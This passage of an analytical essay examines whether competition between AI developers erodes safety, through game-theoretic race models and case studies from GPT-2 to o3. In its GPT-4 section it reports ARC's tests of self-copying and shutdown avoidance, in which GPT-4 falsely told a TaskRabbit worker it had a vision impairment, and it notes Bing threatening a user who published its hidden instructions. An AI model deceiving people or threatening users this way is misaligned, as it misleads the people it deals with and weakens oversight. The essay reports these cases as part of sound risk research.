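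A team with no rivals would choose total safety, so in this model OpenAI's founding could only have increased the risk of disaster. The founders, who distrusted Google, would have rejected the premise that every team is equally competent and equally unwilling to cause a disaster. The model can show how much risk an extra competitor adds, but not whether that competitor's greater care would outweigh the added risk.

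### Which assumptions matter most

The model assumes that one team wins and that whatever the others build later makes no difference. The language-model race has not looked like this so far. A defender of the assumption can reply that the decisive prize comes only with AGI. Gwern challenges this reply in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* by asking what a country would do after reaching AGI a year or two before its rival. If it waits while the rival catches up, it has gained little by being first. In the model, this works like a lower e, because losing the race is less bad.

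Developers could also lower enmity, e, by promising to share what they win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a promise to the model, which would apply to extremely large profits. Under its payoff formula, two fully informed teams can each expect 0.17 when enmity is 1 and 0.44 when it is 0.5, so both have reason to make the promise before they know who will win. OpenAI's profit cap had a similar stated purpose, but it gave competitors no claim on profits above the cap.

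Some safety practices involve a clearer trade-off with speed than others. Testing a finished model for months delays its release, as it did with GPT-4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this kind of delay as an example of how a careful company can lose customers to a less careful one. Training on human feedback, however, made OpenAI's models more useful as well as easier to direct, so a developer would do it even in a fierce race. Competition should therefore do the most damage to precautions that users never notice, such as tests for rare dangers.

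The model also has no customers or regulators. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares AI with the pharmaceutical industry, where competition is intense and being first is worth a lot, but companies rarely compete by making drugs less safe. A regulator has to approve each drug, doctors and patients prefer drugs with a good record, and insurers add pressure. These checks are much weaker for AI developers, partly because customers find it hard to judge how safe an AI model is.

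Investors punish some mistakes, such as Bard's wrong answer about a telescope, but anyone could check that answer. Investors can't easily find out that a developer skipped a test for a danger that has not yet appeared, and much of any resulting harm might fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

Finally, the teams in the model know exactly how much risk they are taking, but real developers have to guess, and their guesses differ widely. The team that most underestimates the danger will tend to take the fewest precautions, and so win more often than its skill alone would predict. In this respect the real situation is worse than the model, even if every team has good intentions.

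### Races with many steps

Armstrong's teams make a single choice, but real developers can see how a risk turned out and adjust. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han and colleagues modeled a longer race, won by the first team to complete W steps of development. A safe team takes precautions that reduce its payoff at each step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team skips them and moves at a higher speed, v, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its own gains. The model is evolutionary, so teams tend to copy whatever has worked for others rather than calculate the best strategy. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) applies the same game to networks, in which some developers have many more competitors than others.

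A simplified version, with only the final prize, shows how it works. Two safe teams finish together and share the prize. Two unsafe teams also share it but finish v times sooner, so they earn v times as much per step if they avoid disaster. If p is the probability of disaster, both teams do better by being unsafe when

(1 − p)v > 1

An unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If half of all teams are unsafe, an unsafe team therefore wins three-quarters of a prize on average, while a safe team wins a quarter. Unsafe behaviour then earns more when

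3(1 − p)v > 1

Suppose v is 1.5. If the probability of disaster is below 33%, the teams are better off taking the risk. If it is above 78%, unsafe teams fail so often that others stop copying them. Between 33% and 78%, the teams would do better if they were all safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway.

A rule that forces teams to be safe helps them only in that middle range. Below it, the rule would slow down teams that gain from speed, so Han and colleagues did not treat regulation as obviously good. But this conclusion depends on the disaster harming only the team that causes it. If it also harms the public, a risk that benefits developers may still be bad for everyone else.

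*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a game like this. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. Their general willingness to take risks could not by itself explain this behaviour. A simple evolutionary model with a few conditional strategies reproduced the main patterns. The result is only suggestive, because players in an experiment have far less to lose than a company and no board or lawyers to restrain them. Still, it suggests that developers may take more risks when they fall behind. The Armstrong model misses this danger because in that model the leader takes the risk and the runner-up never wins.

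*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two countries competing over a risky technology. Each can use the technology immediately or wait until it understands the risks better. If the countries are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one is far behind, the weaker one waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. This agrees with Armstrong's result. But if they are very hostile and the weaker country is not far behind, it may gamble on an unsafe version because it expects to lose otherwise. Catching up then lowers the risk, because it no longer needs to gamble.

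A close race can be safer or more dangerous than an uneven one. Falling further behind changes little for a developer that can't win anyway. A developer that has a real chance of winning, but only by cutting corners, is more worrying.

In the same model, safety research can increase the overall risk. Suppose a powerful version of a technology has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, a weaker version has a 5% chance, and a country will accept at most 25%, so it uses the weaker version. If research then halves the powerful version's risk to 20%, the country switches to it, and the overall risk rises from 5% to 20%. Everyone is safer than before only if research brings the powerful version's risk below 5%. These numbers are invented, but people do respond to safety improvements by taking more risk, and a developer could use a modest advance in safety to justify a much larger advance in capability.

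Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, examine whether the leader could get the country behind it to give up one kind of technology in exchange for other discoveries. When the rewards for coming first are high, this bargain works only if the gap between them is moderate. If the two are nearly level, the weaker country has too good a chance of winning to agree. If they are far apart, the leader has little reason to share.

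### Can self-interested developers slow down?

Two economic models from late 2026 let developers respond more freely to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may end both firms' profits; otherwise there is no danger. The firms can "race" at speed 1 or "pace" themselves at speed g.

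Each firm's profit grows at a rate of α times its own speed, and shrinks at a rate of β times its rival's speed. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α. If its rival slows down too, the firm gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), because it also escapes the damage from the rival's progress. What the firms do depends on how these two amounts compare with λ, the effective rate of disaster if they race:

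| Danger of racing | Outcome |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both firms race |
| λ between the two amounts | Both racing and both pacing are stable |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing is stable, and permanent racing is not |

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two amounts are 0.5 and 1. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with λ at 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing. But a leader whose rival never slows down prefers to race, which is worth 0.3448 to it, compared with 0.3396 for slowing down for a while. This difference of only about 1.5% is enough to keep both firms racing if each expects the other to race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had earlier set out conditions that make the cooperative outcome more likely.

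Faster progress on safety also makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by waiting for safety to improve. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when danger rises steadily the further a firm goes beyond the safe level, racing remains a possible outcome even if safety improves very fast.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder in this model. If each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, it can build a lead before the rival reacts, and a long enough delay can make cheating worthwhile. Information is dangerous in Armstrong's model, where teams learn how close they are and then make one final choice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep watching and start racing if the other one does, so information lets them enforce restraint. Rankings of released models show who is ahead but not what each developer is training internally, so they provide the dangerous kind of information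 more readily than the kind that supports restraint.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much competition speeds up development. Its model covers the period between an AI that can automate programming for AI research and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, chosen to serve the developers' joint interests, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

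Developers go too fast for two reasons in this model. Each one wants to win the prize, and each bears only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard H, where the chance of catastrophe is

1 − exp(−H)

A 75% chance corresponds to an H of 1.39. The developers discount the future by 0.25% a month. Without a prize for coming first, a developer would accept a month's delay whenever it reduced the developer's own third of H by at least 0.0025, and so total H by at least 0.0075. At racing speed, another month of delay would reduce total H by 0.083, about 11 times as much. Gan attributes the developers' refusal to wait mainly to competition for the prize.

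This argument assumes that the developers know the danger is 75% and race anyway. If their leaders believe the danger is much smaller, that belief can explain their speed without a strong desire to win. Consistent with this, Gan's results show that the contest explains, on average, about 65% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit when the danger is 75%, but 44% when it is 25%.

At the start, the common limit would also be very close to a complete pause in capability research. The developers' compute doubles every six months, so halving the share of it they spend on this research extends the period only from 18 months to about 22. By Gan's formula, extending it to 69 months means cutting that share from 50% to roughly 0.06%.

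In Armstrong's model, equally capable teams are the most dangerous, because any of them can still win by cutting corners. Like Armstrong and his co-authors, Gan finds that each developer races harder when there are more of them. But he also finds that they would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published every advance immediately, since a team that cut corners would share the results with its rivals and gain no lead. Real open models fall far short of this, because developers release them late, keep some research private and can't prevent foreign competitors from using what they publish.

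### When winning is not worth it

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in TIME in 2023 that rushing to build AI could be the wrong choice even for someone who cares only about their own side. In the usual account of an arms race, the race is bad for both sides, but each is still right to take part because falling behind would be worse. Each side in an ordinary arms race can also hope to win, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. Brockman had made much the same point to Musk in 2018.

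*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* puts the argument in a simple mathematical form. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building AI whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither built it. Suppose a side gains 10 points if it wins with a safe AI and loses 10 if its rival does, and both sides lose 90 in a catastrophe. If both build, each is equally likely to win. The table shows one side's expected points at two levels of danger.

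| What the two sides do | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| You build, your rival pauses | 5 | −10 |
| You pause, your rival builds | −14 | −26 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |

With a 5% danger, this is a prisoner's dilemma. You gain by building if your rival pauses, and you lose less by building if your rival builds. With a 20% danger, you should still build if your rival does, but you are better off pausing if your rival pauses, so neither side would want to break an agreement to pause. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part and who settle for rabbits if they don't trust one another.

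If W is the value of winning, D is the cost of a catastrophe and q is its probability, the change comes when q passes

W/(W + D)

which is 10% in this example. Amodei and Musk have both publicly put the danger at 10% or more. If they also think a catastrophe would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good, their own estimates imply that they should want a pause that others would join.

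Armstrong's model already includes much of Grace's point, which depends there on the value of enmity, e. On Armstrong's scale, the preferences in the table give an enmity of 0.2, because losing to a safe rival is much closer to winning than to catastrophe. With μ at 1, two teams that don't know their capabilities would choose total safety, and two fully informed teams would have a 19% risk of catastrophe. The model's alarming results come from teams that consider losing almost as bad as catastrophe.

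People who expect a race to continue have given several replies. In a post quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Hunter Ash argued that deterrence can't work unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%, because a rival could build a safe AI in secret and win before anyone could respond. The formula gives a threshold of 50% if winning is as good as a catastrophe is bad. A commenter on the post thought winning might be worth that much to some people, such as an ageing leader who expected AI to extend his life. Ash and Grace could therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about racing because they value winning differently.

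The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more practical objection in 2024. He thought any treaty would be unstable because a country could break it and reach a decisive advantage within months. The objection applies to a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that pauses in the 20% case still loses heavily if its rival secretly builds. Even with stag hunt payoffs, the two sides would need a way to check on each other.

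An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that countries will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they see certain defeat as worse. The table partly supports this, since building is the better response to a rival who builds. But defeat is certain only if the rival builds, so the argument can't explain why both sides should start.

The table also leaves out the possibility that joining the race makes it more dangerous. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if your rival builds alone, because they take more care, and 20% if you compete. You would then expect −18 whether you paused or joined. If competition raised the danger any further, pausing would be better even though your rival was building. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) relies on this kind of effect. It argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, because it increases the danger, makes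 opponents more likely to race, and brings smaller benefits than its supporters expect.

The size of the effect matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it. The case for joining the race is stronger if most of the danger comes from the technology itself and would exist at any speed, because one developer's restraint then adds little safety. It is weaker if a few extra months allow researchers to find and fix serious problems.

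### Can talk of a race create one?

When each side will pause only if it expects the other to pause, what they believe about each other can decide the outcome. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned about this in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, when companies and governments were increasingly describing AI development as a race. They thought that both the competition and the language used to describe it could encourage people to neglect safety and could raise the risk of conflict. They asked AI researchers to consider describing their work in ways that would encourage cooperation.

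A government that hears its rival is racing increases its own spending, and the rival treats this as evidence that it was right to hurry. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a collection of essays from Cambridge University whose contributors make the same argument about the United States and China. They think it matters less whether the two countries are actually in a race than that saying so could start one.

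The word "race" also implies a finish line, which AI development may not have, according to an article in Lawfare. The article argues that the metaphor makes modest advantages seem necessary, so policymakers stop weighing the benefits and drawbacks of rules as they would for other technologies. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) had similarly argued that describing AI development as an arms race misrepresents the technology's real risks and adds new ones.

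Some of the people who describe AI development as a race with China benefit from that idea. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting it in advertisements, policy papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used it in an essay against safety regulation, in which he called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. The Transformer article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support for his earlier argument. The threat could also be real even if a company has a commercial reason to describe it.

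A sceptic could answer that competition produced the language. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including competition between industry laboratories to hire from a limited number of researchers. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, changing the language will achieve very little, since each will build regardless of what it expects the others to do. The argument about rhetoric is strongest if Grace is right about the payoffs.

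In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) also responds to the objection that developers call themselves racers and behave like racers. She imagines chess champions playing fiercely in what turns out not to be a chess tournament. People can try very hard to win without having checked what the prizes are for. Their effort shows that they believe speed will benefit them, but not that they are right.

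OpenAI's early history fits neither side perfectly. Altman and Musk first discussed competing with Google in private, so public rhetoric probably did not make them want to. But Altman's case for entering the race depended on what he believed others would do.

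## Did competition change safety practice between 2018 and 2023?

Competition made at least one developer less careful. Google had refused for three years to release chatbots like Bard. In March 2023 it opened Bard to the public in response to ChatGPT, over the objections of its own reviewers. The evidence that competition made Microsoft and OpenAI less careful is weaker. Developers also made sacrifices for safety in this period, though mostly while they believed they were ahead.

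### What would count as evidence

A developer may release a faulty product because it missed the fault or thought it minor, not because it was racing. Before blaming a rival, one would want evidence that the developer changed its practice, a document or witness connecting the change to the rival, and no better explanation. Claims of restraint need the same scrutiny, because a company can delay a product that isn't ready and call the delay caution.

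Public evidence of haste comes mostly from leaks, former employees and Musk's lawsuit, while evidence of restraint comes mostly from the companies' own announcements. A developer could also do more safety work every year and still do less than it would have done without rivals. OpenAI tested GPT-4 far more thoroughly than GPT-2, but GPT-4 was also far more capable, so the increase alone doesn't show how competition affected safety practice.

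### GPT-2 and Claude

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the others in May, August and November. In the meantime, OpenAI and several outside groups looked for ways to abuse the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes the results. In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave a version half its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI saw no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it.

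OpenAI took other developers into account throughout. In February it acknowledged that some of them could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped that a delay would give the field time to discuss the dangers. In May it said that the chance of others replicating and publishing the model was one factor it had weighed before releasing the next version. OpenAI's restraint became less useful in August, when two graduate students from Brown University released their own copy, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and again in September, when Salesforce released a slightly larger model.

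The students were hardly racing OpenAI, though, since they weren't competing with it for customers and it had none to lose. OpenAI's own research also gave it a good reason to release the full model, because the last increase in size made little difference to readers.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explained that the company had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic therefore cited its competitors' position as a reason for both the delay and the release. OpenAI had done much to close the gap by releasing ChatGPT.

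Anthropic published this account of its own motives in the same month it began selling the product. As a young company, it might also have lacked the engineers and computers to serve many users. But it had raised $580 million in 2022 and could have afforded a small public test, so its explanation is believable. It passed up a chance to release the first popular chatbot, and that chance turned out to be very valuable.

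Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude probably did little to slow anyone else. Its restraint could not reassure competitors who didn't know about it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and may have hurried because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot.

### The testing of GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card describing the model's risks and safeguards. According to the card, OpenAI spent six months of that time on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. More than 50 outside experts helped look for dangers. Cybersecurity specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short programs but was poor at exploiting them. A tester used GPT-4 with chemistry tools to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, and OpenAI warned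 that someone could use the same method to find a replacement for a dangerous compound.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, acquire money and avoid shutdown, and found it ineffective at doing so. ARC connected GPT-4 to software that let it run code and delegate tasks to copies of itself. In one test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the freelance site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps programs out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

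OpenAI admitted that these tests were incomplete. ARC had received earlier versions of GPT-4, while the final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. ARC also couldn't fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning might have revealed abilities that ordinary testing missed. OpenAI launched GPT-4 without waiting for ARC to test the final version or do its own fine-tuning, though it wrote that both were needed to judge these risks reliably.

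The same system card contains the period's clearest written link between safety work and competition. OpenAI used the term "acceleration risk" for its worries about "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards", the spread of bad norms, and faster AI development. It gave this risk as one of its reasons for going more slowly and spending six months on the work.

OpenAI also recruited expert forecasters to predict how changes in the timing, publicity and commercial terms of its launch would affect concrete signs that the race was accelerating. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI added that recent releases had shown that a quiet launch has a limited effect, especially when a new ability is easy to use. It was probably thinking of ChatGPT, which became famous with very little promotion.

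OpenAI published no figures for the size of these effects and called its approach experimental. A separate evaluation suggested that GPT-4 would affect international stability mainly by increasing demand for competing products in other countries.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, with a live demonstration and a list of companies already using it, rather than wait another six months until September. It may have judged that the benefits to users outweighed the extra acceleration, or that Google would catch up regardless. But OpenAI had been warned about the acceleration in work it had commissioned itself.

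Microsoft had also given some people access to a form of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. On launch day, Microsoft disclosed that Bing had been using an early version of the model for the past five weeks.

### Bing and the test in India

In February 2023, Bing's chatbot told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It insisted to another user that the year was 2022, and it threatened a student who had published its hidden instructions.

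Microsoft said conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. Ten days after the launch it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day. Kevin Scott told Roose that their exchange was "part of the learning process" and that Microsoft could not have discovered such behaviour in a laboratory.

Scott had a point, because a limited group of testers can't try everything the public will. But Microsoft had been testing a chatbot with the same code name, Sydney, on users in India since late 2020, at first with older models. In November 2022 a user complained on a Microsoft support forum that Sydney was "misbehaving". Microsoft therefore had at least some warning before the launch, although it is unclear whether anyone senior saw it.

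There is good evidence that Microsoft's managers felt they had to hurry. In October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, spoke to an ethics team that had just lost most of its members in a reorganisation. He told them Scott and Nadella were putting "very, very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly, according to a recording obtained by the newsletter Platformer. Microsoft laid off the rest of the team in March 2023, but said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI elsewhere in the company. In his email about the advantage of being first, Sam Schillace also called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things Microsoft could fix later.

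Competition with Google is therefore a good explanation for the timing of Bing's launch. It is less clear whether Microsoft would have found the fault if it had waited. The company had designed the chatbot as a search tool and had not expected people to talk to it for hours, so it might have spent the extra months testing search answers.

Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India broke an agreed procedure. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve important releases. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing containing GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, but after the article appeared it confirmed that it had mixed answers from an early version of GPT-4 into small tests, and that the board had approved the tests only afterwards.

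According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified at Musk's trial that the company became more focused on products after she joined. When she arrived, she said, it was very focused on research, and people often talked about AGI and safety. Under cross-examination, she accepted that building AGI probably required a lot of money. She also conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

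Nothing above links the test in India to a rival. Microsoft often tests changes to Bing on small groups of users, so habit could explain the test equally well, as could confusion about the new board's authority.

TechCrunch describes the incident as one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman. Piedmont Exedra reports that Tasha McCauley, one of those directors, testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was meaningfully overseeing the company. She had expected the stakes for AI safety to become much higher.

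In a recorded deposition about a separate dispute over safety review, Mira Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Her account calls for some caution because she now runs a competing company. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, so she was not simply taking Musk's side (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Her testimony is fairly good evidence that someone at OpenAI wanted to avoid a safety review, but it doesn't establish why.

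### Google's reviewers and Bard

The case against Google is stronger because the same company made opposite decisions about much the same technology. In January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, The New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI products. The plan included a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether products were fair and ethical.

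Two employees who reviewed Google's AI products then recommended against releasing Bard because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements, the newspaper reported that April. Jen Gennai, who ran the responsible innovation group, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Bloomberg described similar objections from employees who had tried Bard before the launch. One called it a "pathological liar", and another wrote that its scuba diving advice would probably lead to serious injury or death.

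Gennai disputed this account of her conduct. She told the Times she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and that the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether Google should proceed. She told Bloomberg she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited experiment with guardrails and disclaimers. Google said it was still investing in the teams that applied its AI principles.

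Executives normally make the final decision, so Google may have followed its own rules. But this doesn't explain why, in 2023, executives accepted a fault that had helped keep LaMDA from the public in earlier years. Google had improved the model without fixing that fault, and ChatGPT had shown how readily people would tolerate it.

Google's old policy may have been too strict. Bard did no obvious serious harm, and millions of people found such chatbots useful. But Google changed its mind within weeks of a competitor's success, not after a calm review of its policy.

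### The argument over *Decoding Intentions*

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner used some of these cases in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They asked how outsiders can distinguish a sincere promise from an empty one. Their answer, borrowed from the study of international relations, was to look for actions that would be costly for someone who did not mean it. They described four ways in which a signal can be costly:

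- tying hands, or making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break;
- sunk costs, which the sender pays at the start and cannot recover;
- instalment costs, which the sender will have to pay in the future and cannot offset;
- reducible costs, which the sender pays at the start but can offset later.

"Decoding Intentions" cited Anthropic's delay of Claude as an example of instalment costs, since the company accepted the loss of future revenue. The paper contrasted the delay with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused elsewhere, but judged that few people had noticed Anthropic's signal. It described the GPT-4 system card as useful to researchers, but argued that the much more conspicuous launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed the card as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety.

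Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. The New York Times reported the following month that Altman had complained to her about the paper and then emailed colleagues about it. He thought it could damage OpenAI while the FTC was investigating the company, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as an academic study of how the public can interpret the intentions of companies and countries.

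Altman reportedly objected to the critic's position as a director and to the timing, neither of which is a reason to think the criticism was wrong. A chief executive can still reasonably object when a director publicly compares the company unfavourably with a competitor. The paper does have weaknesses, since it relied largely on press reports for the effect of ChatGPT on other companies, and on Anthropic's own explanation for the delay of Claude. Its treatment of the lost revenue purely as a cost was also too generous to Anthropic, because a reputation for caution later helped the company attract researchers and business customers.

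### What Brockman and Russell said in court

Greg Brockman testified on 5 May 2026 that competition had affected Musk's attitude to safety as early as 2018. He said that Musk, when announcing his departure from OpenAI, told staff he would pursue AI at Tesla without regard for safety. AFP's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* quotes Brockman recalling that Musk said there was "no purpose" if "the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not", meaning that careful developers achieve nothing if careless ones win. According to *Open AI’s direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far* (2026), Brockman also recalled Musk saying that Tesla would keep its AGI work secret because its shareholders wouldn't like it.

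Brockman had a large financial interest in the case. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that he told the court his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, and that Musk's lawyer asked why he had not given most of it to the nonprofit. He was also recalling remarks from eight years earlier that made his opponent look bad. Joshua Achiam, another OpenAI witness, remembered Musk wanting to move faster, which supports what Brockman said about hurry but not what he said about ignoring safety.

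Musk described himself very differently, telling the court that AI could end up "killing us all" unless it stayed out of reach of people who wanted to profit from it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). His own for-profit AI company makes that hard to accept, and the judge remarked on it before the jury came in. Even if Brockman remembered Musk's words correctly, they were about Musk's plans for Tesla, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI or DeepMind became less careful.

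Stuart Russell, the only expert witness Musk's lawyers called on AI itself, testified that the "winner take all" struggle to build AGI was a threat to humanity. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that they paid him $5,000 an hour. His concern predated the trial, as he had co-signed an open letter in March 2023 (*Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*). The letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Russell was there to explain the technology and its dangers, and had not watched OpenAI or Google make the decisions in question, so his testimony supports the theory that racing is dangerous but does not show how often it changed a company's practice.

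### Where competition rewarded safety work

Some safety work improved the product, so competition gave developers a reason to do more of it. Training on human feedback is the best example. OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content. The training had little effect on ability, as GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on a set of exams before it and 74.0% after. However, it made the model's confidence in its answers a worse guide to whether they were right.

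OpenAI had worked on this kind of training with DeepMind, as Brockman told a congressional committee in 2018. The two companies were already competing for researchers, but neither was selling a chatbot, and both could publish the results without giving up revenue.

By 2024, developers were advertising safety to business customers. *Inside Google DeepMind's effort to understand its own creations* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that these customers provided the only significant revenue from the technology and were wary of embarrassing mistakes. OpenAI's competitors hoped that a better reputation for safety would persuade some of them to switch. Albergotti argues that every AI company should want to work hard on safety because it also makes models more reliable.

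Albergotti's argument works for faults that customers notice, such as offensive answers and invented facts, but much less well for the dangers ARC was looking for. OpenAI's choices fit this pattern. It put a lot of work into GPT-4's everyday behaviour but launched the model before ARC had tested the final version.

Safety procedures also improved under competition. Helen Toner said in a deposition that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear way to test whether they were safe. She still thought the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, Lopatto (2026) reports. The praise was faint, but Toner had voted to remove Altman, so her admission of progress is better evidence than the company's own claims.

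### What happened after 2023

If competition was making developers less careful, the problem should have become worse as more of them reached the frontier. Several later reports suggest it did. Jan Leike worked on human feedback at DeepMind before co-leading OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had sometimes struggled to get compute, although OpenAI had publicly promised it 20% of what the company had secured by mid-2023. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

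Leike had inside knowledge of OpenAI, and his complaint about compute was specific. But he blamed products in general and did not name a rival. He then joined Anthropic, so competition also gave him somewhere to continue his safety work.

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o that month was more directly connected to a competitor. Employees told The Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week and planned the launch party before it knew the results. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to announce the model before Google's annual conference, which began the day after the release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

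In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangerous abilities. Some testers of the reasoning model o3 had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, but METR, a nonprofit that grew out of ARC's testing team, publicly said that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time. OpenAI responded that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

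Testing can be shorter without being worse. By 2025, OpenAI already had tests that it had needed to invent for GPT-4, and it was releasing models more often, with smaller changes between them. But automation helps most with questions testers already know how to ask. If people took two months to discover some of GPT-4's abilities, a few days of testing a more capable model would probably miss some too.

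The table rates how well the evidence connects each case with competition. It does not rate how dangerous the release was.

| Case | Effect on safety practice | Link to a rival | Other explanations | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Delayed release | OpenAI considered when others would copy it | Fear of misuse; little misuse found later | Weak |
| Claude, 2022 | Delayed release | Anthropic did not want to speed up the race, and released Claude once others had caught up | Limited staff and computers | Moderate, but mostly Anthropic's word |
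| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Six months of safety work, then launch despite the forecasters' advice | OpenAI named racing as a reason for the work | Ordinary product development; benefits to users | Moderate for restraint, weak for haste |
| Bing, February 2023 | Public release with a serious fault | Pressure from managers and the contest with Google | Microsoft did not foresee long conversations | Moderate |
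| Test in India, 2022 | Joint safety board bypassed | None established | Habit or confusion about approval | Weak as evidence of racing, strong as evidence of a lapse |
| Bard, March 2023 | Reviewers overruled and an old policy dropped | Faster reviews after ChatGPT | A better model; greater public tolerance of errors | Strong |
| Human feedback, 2017–23 | More safety training | Customers preferred the trained models | It was useful even without rivals | Moderate |
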